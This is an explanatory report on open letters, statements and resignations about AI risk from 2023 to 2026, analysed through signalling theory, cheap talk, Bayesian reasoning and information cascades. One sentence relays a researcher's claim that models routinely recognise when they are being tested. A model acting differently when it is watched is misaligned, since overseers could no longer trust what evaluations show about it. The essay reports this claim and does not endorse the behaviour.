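# Signed AI risk statements and costly refusals as evidence of concern

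## Signed statements, resignations and what they are taken to show

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have made that fear public mainly by signing open letters and short declarations, and by leaving jobs at AI companies or turning down work they objected to. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on the social network X. His post passed 100 million views within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and politicians in the United States and Britain responded within about 48 hours.

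An obvious explanation is that people believed the man who quit because quitting a job requires a sacrifice and signing a letter does not. That may be right, but only if the resignation was a large sacrifice and the signatures were not, readers noticed the difference, and the difference drove the attention. Earlier resignations cast doubt on this explanation. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026 reached roughly 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the gap between these posts and Coxon's to timing, since the public had turned against AI data centres by the time Coxon posted.

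### Signed statements

Signed statements, public texts to which people add their names, differ greatly in what they ask for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed signers to nothing further. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) urged governments to reach an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours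 of AI by the end of 2026.

The rules on who may sign also differ, so the totals are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, invites any reader of its page to add a name. It counts 31,810 signatures on the pause letter and 134,015 on a later call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, confirmed its signers by email or personal contact and had a little over 300 at launch, according to Fortune (2023). Only employees of AI companies could sign the July 2026 letter, so its thousand signatures are better evidence of what people close to the technology think than the 134,015 on the superintelligence call.

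### Costly refusals

A costly refusal means giving up a job, pay, shares or a contract because of an objection to the work. That motive can be hard to establish, since people often leave jobs for several reasons at once. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, the safety systems lead at OpenAI, cited the risks of rapid acceleration when he stepped down. This is a fairly clear case of objection, though it leaves open how much he gave up. Sharma's case is less clear. In the letter quoted in NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), he placed AI among "a whole series of interconnected crises", so his departure expresses a concern wider than AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in May 2024 after disputes over safety, but also after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. It is unclear how much fear of AI contributed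 to his exit.

A company can refuse too. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

### What each can cost

Time is the smallest cost. Adding a name to a web form takes a few minutes.

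Reputation can matter more. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns, so that each expert would know that the others took the risks seriously and knew that everyone else did too. If speaking alone is embarrassing, each added name makes it easier for the next person to sign. The first signers therefore probably risked more harm to their reputations than later ones did, although they all signed the same text.

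An employee also risks losing the employer's goodwill, and with it promotion, trust and possibly the job. Someone who resigns loses their salary until they start another job.

Technology companies pay researchers partly in stock that they earn gradually, and a researcher who resigns loses any stock that has not yet vested. Coxon told the news site Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months and that his stock would have begun to vest at six. He said he still held shares in OpenAI, a former employer, so he did not give up his whole financial stake in the industry. Axios did not put a value on the stock he lost. It added that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested.

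Employees normally keep vested shares for good, but OpenAI once made an exception. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars. Under those terms, a resignation alone does not show whether someone agreed to stay quiet or risked their equity to remain free to criticise the company.

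The last item, future work, is the hardest to measure. An AI company may be wary of hiring a researcher who has denounced another. Companies can also risk future work, as Anthropic risked government business in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Cheap resignations and expensive signatures

It is tempting to file statements under "cheap" and resignations under "costly" and leave it there. The record does not sort so easily.

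In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies to let staff criticise them over risk. They wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, which suggests that signing publicly was risky for people still working at these companies.

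Staff at Google and OpenAI took a similar risk in early 2026 when they signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse Pentagon demands that Anthropic had already rejected. The letter had over 450 signatures when Engadget reported on it, almost 400 of them from Google staff, and the number later approached a thousand. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement that the signers opposed.

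OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 letter, in statements that the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their boss. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers on the first day withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may still have feared their employers or colleagues, and others may have wanted to keep their names off the internet.

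A resignation can also be a smaller sacrifice than the word suggests if it leads to another senior job in the same industry. The same list gives Leike's employer as Anthropic, so within about two years of leaving OpenAI he was working for one of its main competitors. Sutskever signed while at Safe Superintelligence, his own AI company, as Willison (2026) noted. These later jobs don't prove that the two men sacrificed nothing by leaving, because a new post can pay less and people often resign before they have another.

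Coxon signed the July letter and resigned in September, as did Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, two Google DeepMind researchers whose departures Kanchwala (2026) covered in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Probably all three were already worried when they signed, and the letter gave outsiders little help in telling them apart from colleagues who signed because everyone else had.

### Three questions to keep apart

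The question of sincerity is whether the concern a person expresses matches the concern they hold. It arose early, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 extinction statement while continuing to build the technology it warned about, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, since warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Coxon plainly expected the same suspicion. He wrote in his post that this was "not a marketing stunt", and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. The fact that he forfeited his shares is a fair answer to the suspicion of marketing in his case.

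People who stay at AI companies can also be worried. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. While employed there, he publicly backed Coxon's account and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

Sacrifice has almost no bearing on whether the worry is well founded, since people have given up a great deal for mistaken beliefs and a cynic can describe a real danger accurately. What the person knows matters more. *A Right to Warn* points out that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protections work. An insider with access to that information can therefore provide evidence about the danger itself, because of that access and regardless of any sacrifice. An employee who has read alarming test results and merely signs a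 letter is a better witness on this point than one who quits without having read any.

Coxon told Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which is an observation from his work. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to later. That concern is a forecast, and someone without inside knowledge can dispute it.

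Showing that a signed statement or resignation changed policy requires comparing what officials did with what they would have done anyway, and a sequence of dates is not enough to establish that. A warning's effect on policy also doesn't show whether it was correct, since a mistaken warning may lead to a law and a sincere, correct one may achieve nothing. The attention a warning receives is a poor measure of both its effect on policy and its truth. Lichtenberg points out that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that his claim was more credible than Sharma's or that of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk.

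### Four grades of policy response

"Policymakers responded" can mean anything from a post on X to a statute. A policy response here means what officials do after a warning, in four grades of rising weight:

1. A remark. An official speaks or writes about the danger and takes no formal step. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post. A letter of 4 September 2026 published by the New York State Assembly (2026) also belongs here. In it, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on companies to "pace the frontier", the July signers' phrase, but the letter bound nobody.
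2. A hearing or briefing. An official body gives the subject its time. The New York City Council arranged for Coxon to testify on 5 October 2026 at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).
3. A formal proposal. Somebody with the power to do so puts forward or sponsors a bill, a draft rule or a treaty text. After Coxon's post, three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to the Pakistani newspaper The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).
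4. A binding act. A law, order or regulation obliges someone to do something. The three state laws qualify.

The grade measures how far officials went but doesn't show who influenced them. All three state laws had been enacted before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have produced them. The scale also misses responses to warnings that were not aimed at officials. The *Right to Warn* signers addressed their demands to companies, and if a company met all of them, the scale would still record no policy response.

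### The main acts, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's page dates its Statement on Superintelligence to 22 September 2025, but news agencies reported the public release a month later, as in SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The table uses the later date. For the July 2026 letter, it uses the publication date in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

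| Date | Act | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Statement | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | Departure | Lichtenberg |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Statement | Center for AI Safety |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Departures | Lichtenberg |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Statement | *A Right to Warn* |
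| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Statement | SpaceDaily |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | Departure | NE Herald |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Company refusal | TechRadar |
| Early 2026 | We Will Not Be Divided | Statement | Engadget |
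| 24 March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Statement | Future of Life Institute |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Statement | Nolan |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | Departure | Axios |
| September 2026 | Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels leave Google DeepMind | Departures | Kanchwala |
| Early October 2026 | David Robinson leaves OpenAI | Departure | LADbible |

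## What signalling theory says a signature and a resignation can show

Nobody can directly observe how worried a researcher is, so officials, journalists and colleagues have to infer it from what the researcher does. Economists call an act that supports this kind of inference a signal. Signalling theory began with the question of how an employer should interpret a job applicant's qualifications. In both cases, people who lack the hidden quality may have good reasons to act as though they had it.

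### Why a large cost is not enough

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell in advance which applicants will produce work worth 2 and which will produce work worth 1. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but an amount of education y costs the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some education level y* and 1 to everyone else.

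Reaching y* raises an applicant's wage by 1. It costs a less productive applicant y*, so it isn't worth it if y* is above 1. It costs a productive applicant half as much, so it is worth it as long as y* is below 2. If the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only the productive applicants study, and the employer's beliefs about both groups turn out to be right. If y* is below 1 everybody studies, and if it is above 2 nobody does, so in either case the employer can't tell from studying who is productive.

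The signal works because one group has to give up more than the other to send it. If both groups gave up the same amount, Spence points out, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. By the same reasoning, even an act that requires a large sacrifice separates sincere people from insincere ones only if the insincere would give up more by doing it.

A researcher who quits loses the same salary and shares whether or not the stated worry is real, so the financial loss alone doesn't distinguish real worry from pretended worry. But Spence also counts psychological costs, and someone who thinks their work may help to cause a catastrophe probably finds it painful to keep doing it. Leaving ends that pain, which offsets some of the financial loss. A colleague without the worry gets no such relief. Spence also remarks that a person acquiring education "need not think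 of himself as signaling", and the same is true of a researcher who quits for the sake of a clear conscience, without thinking about an audience.

The difference in cost can also disappear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a large up-front sacrifice would not convince them, because an aggressive government would be willing to make it too. Such a government would gain more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, since it could wait and then exploit its advantage. Their argument is about governments, but it also applies to individuals. If a dramatic resignation brings speaking fees and a following, someone who wants those things may be as willing to give up a job as someone who is frightened.

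### What cheap talk can still convey

Signing a one-sentence declaration requires almost no sacrifice, but it can still convey information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and commit the sender to nothing. They showed that a well-informed sender can use such messages to inform a receiver who acts on them, though only roughly, and more precisely when the two want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

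Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the idea with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that is too hard or too easy for her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Between these cases, she wants the employer to think her somewhat abler than she is. The employer can't fix this by assuming she exaggerates, because she would then exaggerate more. Vague claims can still be informative, though, because the next vague claim up may overstate her ability by more than she wants.

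Some invented numbers show how this could work for a warning about AI. Suppose a researcher's concern lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and an official starts out thinking every level equally likely. The researcher would like the official to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. At most two messages can then be credible, "not very worried" and "very worried", with the dividing line at 30. The official guesses 15, the middle of the lower range, on hearing the first message and 65 on hearing the second. A researcher at exactly 30 wants the official to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so either message will do. Researchers below 30 prefer the lower message and those above it prefer the higher one. Nobody gains by lying, and the official learns which range the researcher's concern falls in but not its exact level. If researchers wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more,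 no dividing line would work and the official would learn nothing from talk.

A signature is about as coarse as those two messages, so its value depends heavily on what the signer wants. An academic's signature alone can be quite believable if the academic shares the official's aim of avoiding a disaster at reasonable cost. The head of an AI company may also want to impress investors or shape regulation in the company's favour, so an official has good reason to give that signature less weight.

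The theory always allows an outcome in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore talks nonsense, even when their interests match. Farrell and Rabin think this "babbling" outcome is absurd among people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people usually start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

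Signing a statement does have a small cost, since it takes a few minutes and an unworried person who signs may have to defend the text to colleagues. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) found that as the cost of falsifying some messages shrinks, communication comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. The risk of mild embarrassment therefore adds little to what a signature shows about concern. The risk of losing a job adds a good deal, so the signatures of current employees on *A Right to Warn* in 2024 were more than cheap talk.

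### When the cost falls due

Forfeiting stock on leaving and promising to leave later are costly in different ways. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which is about states that threaten war, Quek (2020) sorts costs into four kinds by whether the sender bears them now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does next. The examples in the table apply this scheme to AI researchers, and the last column gives results from Quek's experiments.

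| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Average credibility (0 to 6) at cost 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, regardless of later conduct | Unvested shares lost by resigning | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Reducible | Now, but recoverable by following through | A share grant declined before threatening to quit | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |
| Instalment | Later, regardless of later conduct | Lower pay in the years after resigning | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
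| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking one's word | Embarrassment after pledging to quit and then staying | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |

Declining the share grant makes an employee's threat to leave more believable. An employee who quits before the shares vest would have lost them anyway, so declining them costs nothing extra, whereas an employee who stays has given up shares they could have kept. Quek gives a more everyday example, a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed.

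Most real acts involve several kinds of cost. A resignation combines shares lost at once with income lost over the following years. Quek gives an observer reason to discount the later loss, because it lies in the future and may never occur. A researcher who leaves one AI company can find a senior post at another, as Jan Leike did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Forfeited shares are not recovered unless the new employer makes up the loss, but giving them up shows only what the person felt on the day of leaving. Patell and Guest stress that a sender's aims can change after the signal. People's worries can change too.

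Signed statements are hard to classify in this scheme. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes public commitments about AI as tying hands, because whoever makes one will be worse off if they go back on it. That is right for a text that commits its signers to something, but the 2023 extinction statement committed them to nothing, so a signer could carry on as before without breaking a promise.

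A pledge to resign looks much stronger, but it can be weak too. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, 747 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and the remaining directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter was not a warning about AI risk, but it shows how a pledge can go untested, because Altman came back and nobody had to choose between leaving and backing down. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relayed reports that staff had little wish to work at Microsoft, and the technology site Wccftech relayed a former employee's description of the threat as a bluff. Breaking the pledge would also have caused each employee little embarrassment if all 97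 percent of the workforce who signed it had broken it together.

The scores in the table come from 1,707 American adults whom Quek recruited online in December 2017. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely it was to follow through. A high sunk, reducible or tied-hands cost made the threat more believable than no cost did, but a high instalment cost made no statistically significant difference. A low cost helped only if it was reducible, meaning that the country could recover it by following through. The other low costs may not have helped because a small sacrifice suggests weak commitment.

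Even at a cost of zero, the average scores for the four threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore affected people's scores more than most of the costs did, so only comparisons along a row mean much. The scores also measure what onlookers believed, which may differ from what they should have believed.

### A worked example

To work out what an observer ought to believe, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often worried people do something than unworried people do it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

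odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

Every number in the next table is invented. Suppose 30 percent of researchers are gravely worried about AI, which makes the starting odds 3 to 7.

| What the observer sees | Share of worried researchers | Share of other researchers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the researcher is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
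| Resigns and cites AI risk | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 90% |
| Signs a letter the employer endorses | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Does not sign the unendorsed letter | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Does not resign over AI risk | 98% | 99.9% | 0.98 | just under 30% |

Applied to 10,000 researchers, these percentages mean that 3,000 are worried and 7,000 are not. Of these, 1,800 worried researchers and 1,400 others sign the unendorsed letter, so 56 percent of its signers are worried. Only 67 researchers resign over AI risk, and 60 of them are worried. Resigning is strong evidence of worry because hardly any unworried researchers do it, even though 98 percent of worried researchers never resign.

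An employer's endorsement makes a signature weaker evidence of concern, because employees who aren't worried can then sign easily. If half of them sign, a signature raises the estimated probability that an employee is worried from 30 percent to only 34 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 letter. Nobody knows how many unworried employees signed as a result, but it is probably a mistake to treat those signatures like signatures on a letter the companies opposed.

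For someone who both signed and resigned, the ratios can be multiplied only if, among equally worried people, those who resign are no more likely than the rest to have signed. Multiplying them would give 60 and a chance of about 96 percent. If everyone who resigns has already signed, the signature adds no evidence beyond the resignation.

Declining to sign is moderately informative here, since it lowers the estimate from 30 percent to about 18, but staying in the job barely changes it. On these numbers, almost every frightened AI researcher still turns up for work, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger is a real example. Staying in the job is therefore poor evidence that a researcher isn't frightened.

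A risky letter is more like a resignation. Suppose signing could end a career, so only 5 percent of worried people and 1 percent of others sign. A signature now raises the estimated probability that someone is worried to 68 percent, compared with 56 percent for the safer letter, but a missing signature lowers it only to 29 percent. When people fear retaliation, a signature is stronger evidence of concern, but the observer learns less from a missing one.

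### Other reasons for resigning

People leave jobs because they are exhausted, a competitor offers more money, or they want to be famous. Someone leaving for any of these reasons might mention AI risk because it sounds nobler. This is a serious objection to the 90 percent figure, which depends on the assumption that only one unworried researcher in a thousand would resign and cite AI risk.

An unexplained departure is very weak evidence of concern. If 12 percent of worried researchers and 10 percent of the others leave in a given year for any reason (these numbers are also invented), the likelihood ratio for an observer who knows only that somebody left is 1.2. The estimate rises to 34 percent, no higher than after a signature on the endorsed letter. Counting every exit from a safety team as a protest therefore reads too much into the departures.

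A public explanation makes a resignation better evidence of concern, but giving one also appeals to people who want attention. If one unworried researcher in a hundred would resign and blame AI risk, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2 and the estimated probability of concern from 90 percent to 46. Such resignations are so rare that the true rate would be very hard to measure. Anyone who quotes the 90 percent should also state the rate it assumes.

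The size and timing of the loss can still help to tell the motives apart. Someone with a rival offer can ask the new employer to make up the lost shares. Someone who is merely tired has good reason to stay a few more weeks if a large block of stock is about to vest. A person who thinks the work is dangerous may be less willing to wait. Suppose that, among researchers who resign and cite AI risk, 20 percent of the worried and 5 percent of the others leave shortly before a vesting date. Leaving at that point would multiply the odds that a researcher is worried by another factor of 4, which raises the sceptical estimate from 46 percent back to 77 percent.

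Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, two months before his stock would have begun to vest, fits this pattern. It isn't decisive evidence, because people whose new job has gone badly also tend to leave in the first few months, before anything vests. Forfeiting the same shares also matters less to a researcher who has already made a fortune than to a junior colleague.

Timing is least useful for ruling out a desire for fame as the motive. Attention comes immediately and a bigger sacrifice makes a better story, so a person who wants fame has a reason to act when they have more to lose. Patell and Guest describe this imitation problem. Later conduct is better evidence, since someone who spends the next two years turning down well-paid AI work is still giving up income after press attention has faded.

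People may also resign for several reasons at once. Worry can cause burnout, and a worried person may welcome a rival offer. A resignation can still be evidence of concern, because the inference depends only on how likely an unworried person would have been to leave on the same terms.

### What signatures do better

While a resignation is evidence about the person who resigns, a count of signatures can show how common concern is across a profession. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers who decide independently, and an outsider who wants to know whether 30 percent or 60 percent of them are gravely worried. On the same invented rates, the outsider should expect about 320 signatures if 30 percent are worried and about 440 if 60 percent are. Chance would typically shift either total by only about 15, so the count would show which is true. The outsider should expect about 7 resignations over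 AI risk in the first case and about 12 in the second, and a total of 9 or 10 would fit either.

The employer's endorsement weakens the count as evidence much more than its size suggests. The expected totals become 530 and 560, and a small mistake about how readily unworried people sign would outweigh the difference. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019) make this point more generally in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*. In their model of protests and petitions, some people take part and others stay away whatever they know, so turnout informs a policymaker only through the people whose choice depends on their information. They also find that when the policymaker's preferences differ widely from the participants', free participation conveys nothing, but costly participation may still be credible.

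The number of signatures on a statement does not show how strongly any signer feels. Each signature shows only that the signer's concern outweighed a few minutes of effort and perhaps some awkwardness. A list of 440 names could consist entirely of people who would not give up a week's pay over their concern. A resignation, if the worry behind it is real, shows that one person's concern outweighed a job, but not whether any colleague shares it.

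### How copying undermines the count

All of this assumes that signers decide independently, but often they don't, because they can see who has already signed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of theory about how people learn from others' choices. An information cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to copy those before them and disregard their own information.

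Two signatures can be enough to make every later one uninformative. Say each researcher has private evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and that evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time. Ann signs first because her evidence points to danger. Bob sees her name. If his evidence agrees with hers, he signs, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he signs. Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did. Together, theirs outweighs her own, so she signs even if her evidence points the other way. Dan, who is next, therefore learns nothing new from her signature. He is in the same position she was, so he also signs whatever his own evidence, as does everyone after him.

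If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the crowd settles on the right answer with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], or about 75 percent when p is 70 percent. A thousand signatures would then be barely better evidence than one person's opinion. If the same thousand people had each acted on their own evidence, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

Carol sincerely concluded from what others did that the danger is probably real. So after a cascade, the number of signatures may still be a fair measure of how many people are worried but very poor evidence that they are right.

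Social pressure can also make a count of signatures overstate concern, because someone who signs to avoid looking disloyal need not believe the text. This may have happened with the OpenAI letter of 2023. Wccftech relayed reports that some employees felt pressure to sign. Staff also had money at stake, since Fortune (2023) noted that they were in the middle of selling shares at an $86 billion valuation and that the sale was very unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Because almost everyone signed, the letter does little to distinguish those who cared from those who were going along.

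The order of signing also matters. If people think the first signer is even slightly better informed than they are, they may all follow, and the whole list would then reflect only that person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. Organisers of AI letters tend to do the opposite and advertise their most eminent signers at launch.

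Even when people decide independently whether to sign, a petition cannot pool their information if each person's is too imprecise, however many informed people there are (Battaglini 2017, *Public Protests and Policy Making*). Talking to each other first can help. In experiments reported in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, policymakers made better choices when members of a group shared their information before deciding whether to protest.

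These results are compatible with cascade theory, because sharing evidence is different from watching who signs. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people who can see the evidence behind earlier decisions eventually get the right answer, and learning stalls only when they see just the decisions. Employees who have spent months arguing over the same test results may therefore be better witnesses than strangers who signed in isolation.

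The yes-or-no form of a signature makes the problem worse. Carol cannot sign a little less firmly than Ann did. If she could state a probability, her figure would vary with her own evidence, and Dan could learn from that figure. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades do not occur when people's actions respond to small differences in what they privately know. Asking researchers one at a time how likely they think a catastrophe is can recover information that is missing from a list of names.

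## What signers and surveyed researchers say they believe

In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, the letter's main request.

Most of these signers didn't share the document's vision of an apocalypse either. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average the sentiment matched his own.

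The study was a course paper for which students emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signer at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. They warned readers about their "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Signers with reservations were probably likelier to reply because they had more to explain. The interviews also took place after the letter had attracted heavy criticism, which gave signers a reason to distance themselves from it. The study shows that some prominent signers thought like Vardi, but it can't establish what share of all signers did.

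### Why they signed anyway

Some signers wanted to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when competition pushed them to hurry. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance of building human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way. He signed because he saw no other way to get as much attention from the press and regulators.

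Many also hoped to reach the public. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel, a software researcher, was among the few who worried most about extinction. He would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks more seriously, and he argued that a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build the technology.

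Every signer who took part thought AI companies were moving too fast, but their other worries varied widely. Most mentioned lost jobs, and others mentioned misinformation, people growing attached to chatbots, or the concentration of power in a few companies.

A signature on the pause letter was therefore decent evidence that the signer was uneasy about the pace of AI development, but a weak guide to which of the letter's claims they believed. This fits cheap talk theory, except that signing a letter someone else drafted lets people overstate their concern without exaggerating in their own words. Vardi was hardly insincere, since he had serious worries and stated them openly, but it would have been a mistake to read his signature as a forecast of doom.

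### A single sentence

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is a single sentence, so it leaves signers much less to disagree with than a longer one would. According to a Verge article copied on the website techyes, the statement was kept to 22 words to make it as broadly acceptable as possible.

At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, written within days of signing. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a serious risk but no cause for panic. After news headlines announced that experts were warning of extinction, Schneier admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

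People with very different beliefs can also sign the sentence, because it gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent or 50 percent. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, guessed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms from AI deserved more weight. Their guess may have been right, but nobody could check it against the statement. The pause letter at least proposed a measure that officials could adopt or reject.

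In the list of signers that akrolsmir saved from the July 2026 employees' letter, 70 of the 1,134 signers added a public comment. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would be well planned.

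These three signatures would look identical without the comments. But only about 6 percent of signers left a comment, and those who did probably hold stronger or more unusual views than the rest.

### Reasons for not signing

A missing signature can be just as misleading. In 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked a longtime co-author and business partner to sign "We Must Act Now", a three-paragraph statement about AI and the economy. The co-author refused and went through the text line by line in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

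The post accepts the opening claim that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and its author would have used a stronger verb than "may". The author also expects AI to transform the economy, though not as fast as the statement suggests, and dislikes that the statement mentions job losses before higher living standards. The author objects most strongly to the closing call for new institutions to "steer" AI, arguing that nobody yet knows what its effects will be and that existing institutions may cope. In a rewritten version, the author calls for the ability to respond quickly instead.

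Brynjolfsson's co-author agreed with much of a statement but refused to sign it because the policy it proposed seemed wrong. Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with because he cared about what it might achieve. People who share a concern can easily disagree in this way about the remedy.

### What researchers say anonymously

An anonymous survey avoids some of these problems. Respondents gain no fame and have little reason to fear their employers, and they can give a number instead of a yes or no. Its organizers also know how many researchers they asked, whereas a list of signatures rarely shows how many people saw the letter and declined.

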